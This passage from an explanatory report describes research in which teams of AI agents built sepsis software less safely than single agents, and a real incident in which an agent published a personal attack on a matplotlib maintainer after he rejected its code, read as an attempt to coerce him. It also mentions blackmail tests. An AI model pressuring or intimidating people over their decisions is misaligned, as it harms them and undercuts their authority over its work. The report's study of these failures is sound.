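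Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to someone else to act. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. They explained much less of the gap in the news task, so diffusion of responsibility may not be the main cause in every task.

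Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system that could change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

Neither the single agent nor the team needed human approval, so autonomy from people can't explain the gap between them. The programmers mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is usually what developers want, and nobody took charge of the result. Giving one agent wider authority made the team safer, the opposite of what we would expect if danger simply rose with an agent's freedom to act.

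The patients were not real, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks where earlier research had found a gap. They also did not test a team with a human safety lead in place of the agent.

### Harm outside the laboratory

Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident that resembles the blackmail tests. An agent known as MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad permissions and tools for personal use. The agent submitted code to the software library matplotlib, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer personally. Lynch and colleagues interpret the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

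Autonomy contributed directly to this harm, because a person who had to approve the article could have stopped it. The attack was on the maintainer's reputation, so it was not physical violence, though it was closer to intimidation than to an accident. The incident is weaker evidence that the agent developed a hostile aim by itself, since whoever sets up such an agent also chooses its instructions.

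The Tallinn delivery robot's unapproved crossing led to injuries, but there is no sign that the robot was trying to hurt or coerce anyone.
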